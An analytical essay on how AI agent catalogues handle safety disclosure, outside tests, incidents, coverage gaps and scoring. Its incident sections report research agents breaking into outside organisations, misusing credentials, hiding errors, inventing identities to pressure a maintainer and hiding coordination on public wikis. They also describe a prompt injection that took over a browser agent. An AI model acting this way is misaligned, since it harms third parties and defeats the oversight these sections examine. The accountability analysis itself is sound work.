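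One measure of selective disclosure is the share of relevant environmental indicators that a company reports, minus the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators account for. The example given is a railway company that produces 27 pollutants and reports 22 of them, or 81%. If those 22 cause only 51% of the damage, the company scores 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means that the company looks more open than it is.

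Counting filled safety fields in the Index is like calculating only the first share. A developer that describes its guardrails and sandbox, runs a bug bounty and publishes a coding score has filled four of the eight fields without releasing any safety test results. Calculating the second share would require weighting each field by its importance. Marquis and Toffel could use estimates of the cost of each pollutant, but nobody has comparable figures for agents, so readers would have to choose their own weights.

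On this measure, a company that reports nothing scores zero, the same as one that reports everything. This is reasonable because a company that publishes nothing creates no false impression of openness. Someone reading a catalogue therefore has to watch for empty entries as well as entries filled with the less important information.

Marquis and Toffel studied 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. The more environmentally damaging companies disclosed less selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny. Marquis and Toffel attribute this to the attention such companies attract and their fear of being caught. If agent developers behave similarly, the most closely watched ones should publish the most representative information. The relatively full entries for OpenAI and Anthropic fit this prediction, but both companies also have more staff to write safety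 reports than most of their competitors.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* uses the related term "safetywashing" loosely, to mean something close to selective disclosure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use it more narrowly, to mean presenting an improvement in a model's general capabilities as an improvement in its safety.

Ren and colleagues combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score per model and measured how closely various safety benchmarks tracked it. MT-Bench, a test of conversational helpfulness that some researchers treat as a measure of alignment, had a 79% correlation with capability, so a developer could raise a model's score just by training a larger model. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) had correlations between −28% and −43%, so greater capability alone would not have improved those scores.

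The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. Ren and colleagues used two common metrics for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across models, one metric had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other had a 20.1% correlation. A company that reported only the first metric could truthfully announce better calibration when its model had mainly become more accurate.

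The concern that safety benchmarks only measure capability may be less serious for tests of agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment scores for the original 21 models, but only −0.16 after the set was expanded to 40. Models with similar capabilities from different organisations also differed in safety, so these benchmarks seem to measure something besides capability.

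### How much is silence worth?

"None found" can be informative, even though it does not mean "not tested", because a developer with good results has a reason to publish them. Marquis and Toffel cite an idea from accounting research that companies volunteer only information that improves their reputations. To extend the argument, suppose every developer has tested its agent and the one with the best results publishes them. Buyers then think less of the others, so the developer with the second-best results publishes too, and so on until only the one with the worst results has anything to gain by not publishing.

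Readers can draw conclusions from a developer's silence about safety only if publishing has few drawbacks and buyers notice who hasn't published. Developers of agents may stay silent because they don't want to help attackers or competitors, because they fear a published number will be used against them in a lawsuit, or because no customer has ever asked.

Developers can have good security reasons to withhold the text of a successful attack, but security is a poor reason to hide that a test took place. Disclosing that an outside firm tested an agent for prompt injection in May, for example, would give attackers almost no useful information. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that developers show sensitive material to confidential reviewers and publish a summary, or make a weaker claim if even that is too risky.

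Legal caution partly explains why developers don't publish safety reports, since customers might rely on even a short statement. Lack of demand is probably the main reason, at least for business software. A missing report suggests missing safety work only if buyers penalise the omission, and many seem satisfied with a security certificate.

A small calculation shows how much these reasons matter. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance that a developer ran its own safety tests on an agent, and that developers publish results for 80% of the agents they test. Suppose also that 5% of untested agents have an entry in the field anyway, perhaps because an annotator counted a test of the model. Out of 1,000 agents, 100 of the 500 tested and 475 of the 500 untested would be marked "None found". Of those 575 agents, 100 were tested, so the reader's estimate for an agent marked "None found" should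 fall from 50% to 17%.

In general, if *p* is the initial estimate, *a* the share of tested agents with published results, and *b* the share of untested agents with something in the field, Bayes' rule gives:

P(tested, given "None found") = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

The table keeps *b* at 5% and varies the other two.

| Share of tested agents with published results | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
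| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 50% | 12% | 34% | 68% |
| 20% | 17% | 46% | 77% |

All of these rates are assumptions, but the Index rules out some combinations. If developers had tested half of the 30 agents and published results for 80% of those, the annotators should have found results for about 13, but they found results for five. With a starting estimate of 50%, the bottom row fits that count much better. In that row, "None found" lowers the estimated chance that an agent was tested only to 46%.

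Whatever the publication rate, counting limits how far a lack of published results should lower a reader's estimate of the share of agents tested. If developers tested 15 of the 30 agents, including all five with published results, then they tested ten of the other 25. A reader who starts by estimating that 50% were tested therefore shouldn't go below 40%, on average, for the agents with no published results. A reader who thinks developers tested only six of the 30 should end up at one in 25, or 4%. The lack of published results can't settle this disagreement, because when nearly all developers publish no results, the answer depends mostly on the starting estimate, and there is no good data for that.

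A gap in safety documentation is more informative when the developer usually publishes such information. OpenAI published a detailed card for ChatGPT Agent, so the lack of one for its Atlas browser means more than the same gap at a company that has never published a safety result. It is still not conclusive, because OpenAI may think the earlier card covers much of the same technology.

The calculation also addresses only whether tests took place, not whether unpublished results tend to be worse than published ones. The late publication of the Comet audit, which had found weaknesses, is consistent with such a tendency, but it is a single case.

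### What documents can establish

A dated document can establish that a developer made a commitment, when, and in what words. The wording determines whether anyone can later show that the developer broke the commitment. Google DeepMind's safety framework once had a threshold for models "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research progress compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. According to Zhu, the next version replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". An outsider could try to check whether progress had doubled since 2024, but would find it much harder to say what counts as substantial acceleration from an unspecified period.

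We can compare the two texts only because someone kept the old one. Zhu stored a copy of each file with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later alteration, and the Index's researchers archived the web pages they cited. With such copies, a customer can prove what a company promised on the day of purchase, even if the page has since changed.

Checking whether a company kept a promise usually takes more than public documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information", which could include the test records that a system card only summarises. The auditors would also need the original wording of the promise. An auditor with only the latest version of DeepMind's framework would not know that the company had once set a figure.

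## What do outside tests and incident records add?

People outside a company can contradict its documents or find behaviour that the documents don't mention. Among products in use, the clearest contradictions involve Perplexity. The incidents that came to light in 2026 were more serious, but nearly all happened in research runs, which product catalogues don't cover.

### Perplexity's documents and other companies' tests

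*The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic signatures and evaded site owners' blocks. A cataloguer relying only on Perplexity's own documents would reasonably record that the company identifies its traffic, because it publishes the names that two of its programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, use when they visit websites.

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, so it can observe requests to them directly. In August 2025 it described setting up new websites that barred all bots, asking Perplexity about them, and getting detailed answers. Perplexity disputed the finding, saying Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own. Settling that dispute would require both companies' logs. Perplexity's argument about robots.txt doesn't address the accusation that it disguised its traffic.

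In Brave's test of Comet, a web page took control of the assistant. Brave told Perplexity in July 2025 and published its findings in August, after Perplexity had issued a fix. Brave then found that the fix was incomplete. Other researchers showed that a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected to Comet. Someone who read only Perplexity's research on preventing such attacks could have thought the problem was under control.

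In the Index, Brave's result belongs under known incidents and reported vulnerabilities, and Cloudflare's belongs under conduct on the web. Cloudflare's result fits less well because it comes from a test of Perplexity's search assistant rather than Comet, so it describes the company more than the listed agent. Entries in the incidents field also depend on which products researchers choose to attack. Researchers have documented prompt-injection weaknesses in Comet and Opera Neon, but that doesn't show that the other three browser agents are resistant.

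Both testers had a commercial interest in their findings, since Brave makes a rival browser and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots. This matters more for Cloudflare's finding, because much of the evidence is traffic data that only Cloudflare holds, whereas another security team could repeat Brave's test on its own copy of Comet.

### Who found the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers and testers found that agents they were training or evaluating had acted against real organisations. The software developer Willison (2026) keeps a chronology of these cases. The table combines it with the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and an October entry in the *Advisories* of CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team.

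| What happened | Who noticed | First public account | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | 3 days after the intrusion ended |
| Claude compromised outside organisations in three incidents, the first in April | Anthropic, in a review of its logs | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 months or more for the earliest |
| Agents in an AISI test targeted real people and organisations, 25 to 28 July | AISI | AISI, 4 August | 1 week |
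| A Meta model broke into another company | Unclear | The Information; Meta confirmed it on 5 August | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents used public wikis as a message board from May | Four outside researchers | Those researchers, early September | Almost 4 months |
| Gemini broke into three companies in May | Google, by July | The Wall Street Journal, 18 September | About 4 months |
| Models reached the live systems of Indian organisations | The models' providers | CERT-In, 15 October | Unknown |

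Hugging Face knew an autonomous agent had broken in but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, an internal team had seen agents communicating through an improvised message board and going online without permission. On-call staff investigated the alert and decided that the evaluation could continue. The monitoring worked but staff misjudged the alert, a failure that a catalogue entry would have missed if it recorded only whether a company monitors its agents.

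Several incidents in the other rows have a common cause. Irregular, which runs security tests for AI developers, hosted tests that led to the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and to another that OpenAI disclosed. The test environments were supposed to be closed but had internet access. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a name it had invented for a fictional target matched a real domain. The incidents at the four developers partly reflect problems with one contractor's tests, so they are not four independent warnings about the developers' models.

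### Why some took months to come out

Developers differed on what they should disclose to the public. Google knew about the Gemini intrusions in July but disclosed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the intrusions didn't warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

OpenAI classed the use of public wikis as misalignment, similar to cases it had already disclosed. According to Fortune (2026), the company argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such behaviour, and did not say when it had learned of this case. The lack of a standard explains some inconsistency between companies. It is a weaker excuse for not telling the people who ran the wikis, who could have used the information with or without a standard.

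Three of the four researchers who found the wiki activity soon reported that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, in May. This report prompted the Wikimedia Foundation to search its own records, where it found agents' edits dating from 12 May, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Nobody at Wikimedia had previously connected this traffic with OpenAI.

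On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They were the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The incidents involved unreleased models that, among other things, hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

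IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was analysing about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe case it had found. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Most of these may be trivial, but any public list of incidents contains only a small part of what the companies have on file.

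India's experience suggests that affected organisations often can't report these incidents themselves. CERT-In learned from model providers that their agents had read business records, including personal data, at Indian organisations, none of which had noticed. CERT-In's advisory doesn't name the providers or date the access, so an outsider can't tell whether the disclosures took weeks or months, or whether the incidents overlap with the cases in the table.

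Transluce, a non-profit research group, investigates AI agents through the traces they leave on public websites. It published five investigations between 23 September and 14 October 2026. In one, agents appear to have used aggressive techniques to collect public data from US and Canadian government websites. Another identified models from MiniMax, Z.ai's GLM series and Grok that tried to get around website restrictions during public benchmark runs, though Transluce did not establish that any attempt succeeded. In two of the five, both the model and the operator are unknown. Transluce can do this work without any company's permission, but without a company's logs it often can't tell whose agent it has found.

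### Research runs are not products

Every incident in the table comes from training, research or evaluation. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says the models lacked the security safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that its products have. OpenAI's later summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and deliberately given the agents internet access. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often ChatGPT Agent or Claude Code would do something similar for a customer.

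The AISI test is the best documented of these cases. AISI set agents a security challenge on two simulated networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says several cases came close.

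AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so the activity was only detected by general security monitoring on 28 July, three days after it started. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Cyber Daily dates the public report to 4 August, which makes AISI the quickest of the testers in the table to disclose its own incident.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is 9 of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are less informative than they look because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

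Anthropic reviewed its own logs and found 6 problem runs in 141,006, a rate thousands of times lower than AISI's. The two figures are compatible because AISI's agents all had internet access and a very hard task, while Anthropic searched a huge collection of evaluations for the few in which Claude had reached real systems. Neither is an estimate of how often deployed agents misbehave.

Researchers disagree about how significant the AISI results are. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the decisions of the people who gave them the task and the access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that similar behaviour keeps appearing at several developers,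 all of which have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

AISI's report gives each of them some support. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. For someone choosing a product, Mitchell's point is probably more useful, because it directs attention to the permissions, approval steps and isolation that limit a model's access to other people's systems.

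No field in the Index would have captured these incidents. The Index covers only publicly available products, so an unreleased research model has no entry. A model such as Gemini is part of several listed products, but the field for known incidents covers only the agent. The simplest remedy would be to add a field for incidents at the developer, next to the one for its safety framework. All five OpenAI entries would then repeat the Hugging Face case, which is a little clumsy but better than leaving it out.

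CERT-In also described a second group of cases, in which the tools were in real use. Criminals had adapted open-source attack agents to break into Indian organisations for money, and CERT-In found them through its own searches and forensic work. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) centres its account of the advisory on this distinction. The Index would miss the criminals' tools as well, because it leaves out agents built for a single specialised purpose.

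### Incident databases as a check

A cataloguer could check every "None found" under known incidents against an incident database. The database's entries are good leads, but they need to be verified. For example, the AI incidents monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes AI-generated summaries of news stories.

The OECD has two entries on overlapping events. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, and *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) followed ten days later, so a simple tally of entries would count the Hugging Face intrusion twice. According to the second summary, "no agents left OpenAI's network". This may mean the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, but readers could easily mistake it for a denial of the break-in that the same summary describes. The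 summary also lists a breach at Modal, a cloud-computing company. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that a customer had left a service open to anyone and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform.

A third entry, OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), concerns a general warning from April rather than a specific incident. The entry is within the monitor's scope, which covers hazards as well as incidents, but it is another reason not to treat the number of entries as a count of harmful events.

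Public databases also lack the evidence needed to explain an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides possible causes into three groups: the system, such as its training data; the context, such as a prompt injection; and the agent's "cognitive" errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To identify the cause, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. News reports rarely contain any of these, and developers have good reasons not to publish all of them, since logs can include a user's browsing history.

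The Hugging Face investigation shows how much the logs can add. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's technical report found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among the hardest 22%. This suggests that the agents turned to one another mainly when they were stuck, and is consistent with AISI's view that near-impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its side of the intrusion, but it had no record of the agents' messages to one another inside OpenAI.

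### Assessors with inside access

A company can let outsiders examine such records at its offices without publishing them. After the Hugging Face incident, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came out on 26 August 2026 and states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. AISI has said it also intends to work with METR on an independent review of its own incident.

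METR, an outside organization, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. For one review, it used a version of the report that included five passages left out of the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence readers couldn't see. This review went deeper than reading a system card, but Anthropic still chose which documents to share.

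In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive material. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

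Embedded assessors can do things that outside assessors cannot. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to deploy them, talk to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. An embedded assessor could, for example, have asked OpenAI's on-call staff why they let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

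| Check | Coverage | Independence | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public testing | Released products that somebody chooses to test | Needs no permission, but the tester may be a competitor | Can show that a weakness exists, but rarely how often it causes harm |
| Incident database | Any event that somebody has noticed and made public | No better than the accounts it collects, which often come from the developer | Usually a summary without logs |
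| Assessor with inside access | A few companies, including their unreleased models | Publishes its own findings, but depends on the company for access | Can include logs, training records and conversations with staff |

The main weakness of inside access is that evaluators may not be independent. Anthropic says in its announcement that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work and no standard for what assessors may see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so its interests are less clearly separate from a developer's than METR's are.

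There are also very few assessors. METR's staff have worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI intends to have METR review its incident too, so a blind spot at METR could affect all three. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help with this problem because a second organisation could run them without working on site.

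Anthropic and OpenAI make only seven of the 30 agents in the Index, and they published more about safety than most other developers. Inside access has therefore added detail about the agents that were already best documented. For an agent such as HubSpot's Breeze, outsiders still have to rely on what the company publishes, tests they can run as customers, and incidents that someone happens to notice.

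## Which agents do catalogues miss, and how fast do entries age?

Breeze at least has an entry, but other agents have none because they are kept in-house, do only one kind of work, became popular after the cutoff, or are documented in a language the cataloguers didn't search. These gaps distort the results in different directions.

### Agents that never go on sale

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released, mainly for economic reasons. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can do part of their job may be worth more used in-house than sold. A company that uses it to build the next system also extends its lead over competitors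 that can't buy it.

The Index includes only publicly accessible products, so its sample of 30 agents probably understates how capable and autonomous the most advanced agents are. It probably also overstates how common safety documentation is, since a company has no customers to inform about a tool that only its staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix a product's visible problems, but internal systems don't get this scrutiny.

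Internal agents may also have weaker safeguards. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called this plausible but knew of no public evidence either way. The less protected models behind the Hugging Face intrusion now provide a little evidence, although they were being evaluated, not helping staff with everyday work. Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before internal use and share it with selected staff and government agencies. That would help regulators but add nothing to the information available for a public catalogue.

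### Specialists, self-run agents and other languages

Staufer and colleagues probably left out the coding agent Cursor and the legal agent Harvey for the same reason as Devin, which is their rule against specialised tools. The Index therefore understates how much people use agents for programming and legal work. It is less clear how the rule affects the safety figures. The first edition, which included specialised agents, had a lower share of agents with published internal safety results, but its many academic projects may explain that. Specialised agents may also need different fields. A law firm would want to know how often an agent invents court cases, and probably wouldn't care how it handles CAPTCHAs.

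OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves, attracted wide attention in early 2026, too late for an entry in the second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. The Index mentions it only as background, citing a CNBC article of 2 February whose headline gives its earlier names, Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Being self-hosted would not have disqualified it, since the Index includes n8n, which people can also run themselves.

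Agents that users configure themselves are hard to describe even when a catalogue includes them, because each user chooses the model, permissions and add-ons, and no company necessarily sees the result. An entry can record the defaults but not what most people run. Leaving these agents out makes it look as though nearly every agent has a company accountable for it.

Language probably biases the safety figures the other way. The Index relies on documentation in English and Mandarin, so a company that describes its safeguards only in, say, Korean would seem to disclose less than it does. Its agent might also be missing from the list of candidates. The researchers mention multilingual search terms but print only English search prompts. Twenty-six of the 30 agents come from American or Chinese companies. Much of that concentration is surely real, but searching mostly in English and Mandarin would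 exaggerate it.

### Sixty-seven agents, thirty or six hundred

The first edition had 67 entries with 33 fields each, for a total of 2,211 cells, while the second had 1,350 cells. For the second edition, the researchers gathered fewer facts in total but more about each agent, and put each one through more checks.

Annotating the 600 or more products in the AIAgentsList directory in the same way would mean filling at least 27,000 cells, twenty times as many as seven annotators filled for the Index. A buyer can learn from a directory that large that a product exists, but not whether anyone has tested it for prompt injection.

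Neither kind of list supports claims about AI agents in general. The Index covers prominent products, so it probably understates how many agents lack published safety results. A random sample of 30 from the directory would describe the typical product better, but it would have at most a 5% chance of including any particular product, such as ChatGPT. Policymakers worried about harm to large numbers of people have good reason to prefer the Index's 30 prominent products. Cataloguers could serve both purposes by recording five or six basic facts about several hundred products and using the full questionnaire for only a few dozen.

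### What counts as one agent?

In the AI Agent Index, Casper and colleagues created one entry for each named system, regardless of release or underlying model. In their example, "HelpfulAgent1.1" and "HelpfulAgent1.2" would share an entry, as would versions running on Claude and on GPT-4o. This keeps the list manageable, but it means one description covers versions that may behave quite differently.

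Agents built on business platforms are harder to count. A company might use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build one agent that answers questions about holiday leave and another that changes customer records. With thousands of customers doing the same, one platform could produce more agents than any catalogue could list. Staufer and colleagues gave each platform a single entry. They also merged a company's ready-made agents with its agent-building kit if both served comparable uses, but kept them apart if they had different audiences, such as consumers and businesses.

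Under these rules OpenAI has five entries and Microsoft has one, so OpenAI's practices have five times the weight in every percentage, even though its customers may not run five times as many agents. A policy change at OpenAI can move a percentage by 17 points, while the same change at Microsoft moves it by three.

The best unit to count depends on the question. Safety frameworks usually belong to a company, so it makes sense to count the 22 developers. Approval steps and emergency stops belong to products, so it makes sense to count products. The risk to outsiders depends on how many configured agents are running and what each can access. The Index doesn't record this information, and developers rarely publish it.

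One decision by a developer can also affect many customers' assistants at once. In its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), OpenAI announced on 26 October that affected business customers could no longer create custom GPTs, which are assistants customers set up themselves, and that it would eventually retire existing ones. A catalogue with a single entry for ChatGPT would record this as one change.

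### Five entries a year later

The table shows what had happened to five of the second edition's entries by late 2026.

| Entry | At the end of 2025 | Later change | What is out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A browser launched in October | OpenAI scheduled its closure for 9 August 2026 | Nearly everything |
| ChatGPT | Safety cells based on GPT-5 | GPT-6.2 Sol arrived in November, after a new desktop app | Safety tests, possibly actions |
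| Codex | OpenAI's coding agent | GPT-6.1 Terra arrived in October | Model |
| Claude Code | Asked before editing files or running commands | An automated check became the default on several plans in August | Approval steps, guardrails |
| Manus | Developed by Butterfly Effect | Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company | Possibly the parent company |

Atlas changed several times before it closed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026) release notes list new builds on 24 February, 3 March and 10 March. The February build, released four days after the University of Cambridge announced the Index, made the agent more persistent at tedious work such as going through hundreds of emails. A more persistent agent may do more without its user's input.

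In March, MacRumors (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas, three of the Index's 30 entries, in one "superapp". OpenAI also planned to extend Codex to productivity tasks beyond coding. It then planned to announce Atlas's closure on 9 July, less than two weeks after the conference at which Staufer and colleagues presented their paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that Atlas's agentic browsing moved into a new ChatGPT desktop app. A cataloguer who deleted the Atlas entry would lose track of a function that people can still use.

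The ChatGPT entry has aged less obviously. Its AI Agent Index page says that the available models vary as OpenAI retires older ones, which is still true only because it is so vague. But the page's safety cells rely on tests of GPT-5, and by 23 November MacRumors was reporting that GPT-6.2 Sol had arrived in ChatGPT's Chat tab.

The Manus entry may have started to go out of date before the snapshot was complete. Wikipedia's *Manus (AI agent)* dates Meta's announcement to December 2025, the month of the cutoff, and the AI Agent Index website lists Butterfly Effect as the developer.

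These five entries can't show how many of the 30 are out of date. Four cover products from OpenAI and Anthropic, which update their products often and announce many of the changes. Entries for SAP or Zapier may have aged more slowly, or changes to those companies' products may have attracted less attention.

Even an annual catalogue that comes out on time is fairly old when people use it. The University of Cambridge announced the second edition of the Index 51 days after the cutoff. If the next edition arrives exactly a year later, the information will be nearly eight months old, on average, when people consult it in between. For comparison, Atlas was on the market for less than ten months.

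Old entries are still useful as a historical record. The website's correction form is for errors in the snapshot, so it doesn't bring them up to date.

### Can an AI agent do the collecting?

People had to fill in every cell of the Index, which is the main reason catalogues are small and slow. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this work an AI agent could do. It assesses AI companies' openness with 100 yes-or-no indicators. Six of the 13 companies hadn't submitted a report, so the researchers looked for the information themselves and ran an agent on the same task in parallel.

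The agent used Anthropic's Claude 4. For each indicator, it received a definition, detailed criteria and an example of a good disclosure. It could make up to ten web searches, limited to the company's own sites and its pages on services such as GitHub, and could extract text from PDFs. It then returned a score of 0 or 1, a confidence level, the evidence with links, a list of what was missing, and a justification.

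The researchers compared the two sets of findings and marked which set had more relevant information. The table gives the average number of indicators per company.

| Indicators | Examples | People found more | Agent found more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream (34) | Training data, computing power | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model (30) | Capabilities, risk evaluations | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream (36) | Usage policies, bug bounties | 2.7 | 8.7 |
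| All (100) | | 8 | 13 |

Across all six companies, the agent found more than the people in 78 of 600 cases and less in 48. They found much the same in the other 474 (79%). Wan and colleagues think the agent did worse on upstream indicators because the evidence is usually deep inside a few long documents. Downstream evidence is often easy to understand but spread across many pages, which suits a program that can keep searching.

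These figures compare what the agent and the human team found. Wan and colleagues don't report how often the agent's scores of 0 or 1 were correct. Their 89.4% agreement rate is for two people who scored the same indicator independently, across all 13 companies. They also didn't compare the agent with a second human team, which might have found some of the same extra information by looking again.

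People mostly erred by overlooking things. The agent did too, but it also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant. Recognizing these often took expertise, and the agent's answers were much longer than the researchers', so there was more to check. The researchers therefore reviewed every item the agent retrieved, and people determined all the published scores.

The results suggest that an agent could help most with fields such as bug bounties and usage policies, where the evidence is scattered, as it is for the downstream indicators. Safety tests are more like the model indicators, where neither side had a large advantage. A search limited to companies' own sites would miss Brave's attack on Comet, so it would be a poor way to fill in the Index's incident field.

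Claude 4 dates from mid-2025, and current models would probably miss less. The newer evidence, from Zhu's comparison of safety frameworks and the OECD's incident monitor, is less direct. Both projects rely on language models, but neither compared its software's results with those of a careful human search, so we can't tell from them how much of the checking people could now safely give up.

### Keeping a catalogue current

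Cataloguers could start by having a program compare each archived page with its live version every week and send any differences to a person. If 5% of the Index's 1,350 cells needed attention in a month, reviewers would have about 68 to check. At 20%, they would have 270. Both rates are assumptions. The program would also have to run new searches, because comparing known pages can't find a new document at a new address.

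Each cell would need its own date. A company's place of incorporation might need checking once a year, and approval steps and models every week or two. When a developer changes the model, the catalogue should mark the old safety results as applying to the previous model until someone confirms they still hold. "None found" needs a date too, because a developer may publish a test the next day.

Every agent would also need an identifier that stays the same when its name changes. In the second edition, for example, the list of candidates includes Google Agentspace, while the finished Index has Gemini Enterprise, apparently the same product under a newer name. Microsoft Copilot Studio in the paper appears as "Copilot Agents" on the AI Agent Index website. With a permanent identifier and a record of mergers, someone looking up Atlas could find both its old entry and the ChatGPT app that took over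 its browsing.

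## Should a catalogue score developers?

Casper and colleagues chose not to make the first AI Agent Index a scorecard, partly because they expected developers to game it. Readers can still score a catalogue by counting its filled cells, which puts Claude Code ahead of Manus 8 to 1 on safety. But this gives a bug bounty the same weight as a third-party test, which readers probably don't intend.

If cataloguers don't design a scoring system, readers will improvise their own. Two groups have scored AI developers repeatedly, one by counting disclosures and the other by asking experts for grades. Their results suggest that scoring can get companies to publish more, but that small differences between total scores mean very little. A catalogue of agents would probably do best to score each product on separate items of disclosure and leave out the total.

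### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies one point for each of 100 things they might disclose about their main model, from what went into it to how people use it. Whether a company earns a point depends largely on the notes that define what counts. For example, one point is for running a public bug bounty that covers the model. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI the point but not Anthropic, because Anthropic had left out key terms of its programme.

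When scoring notes are loosely worded, developers can earn points for uninformative disclosures. In the first two editions, a developer could earn a point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so a phrase as vague as "text generation" was enough. The 2025 edition required a list of the capabilities that the developer had specifically worked on in the later stages of training.

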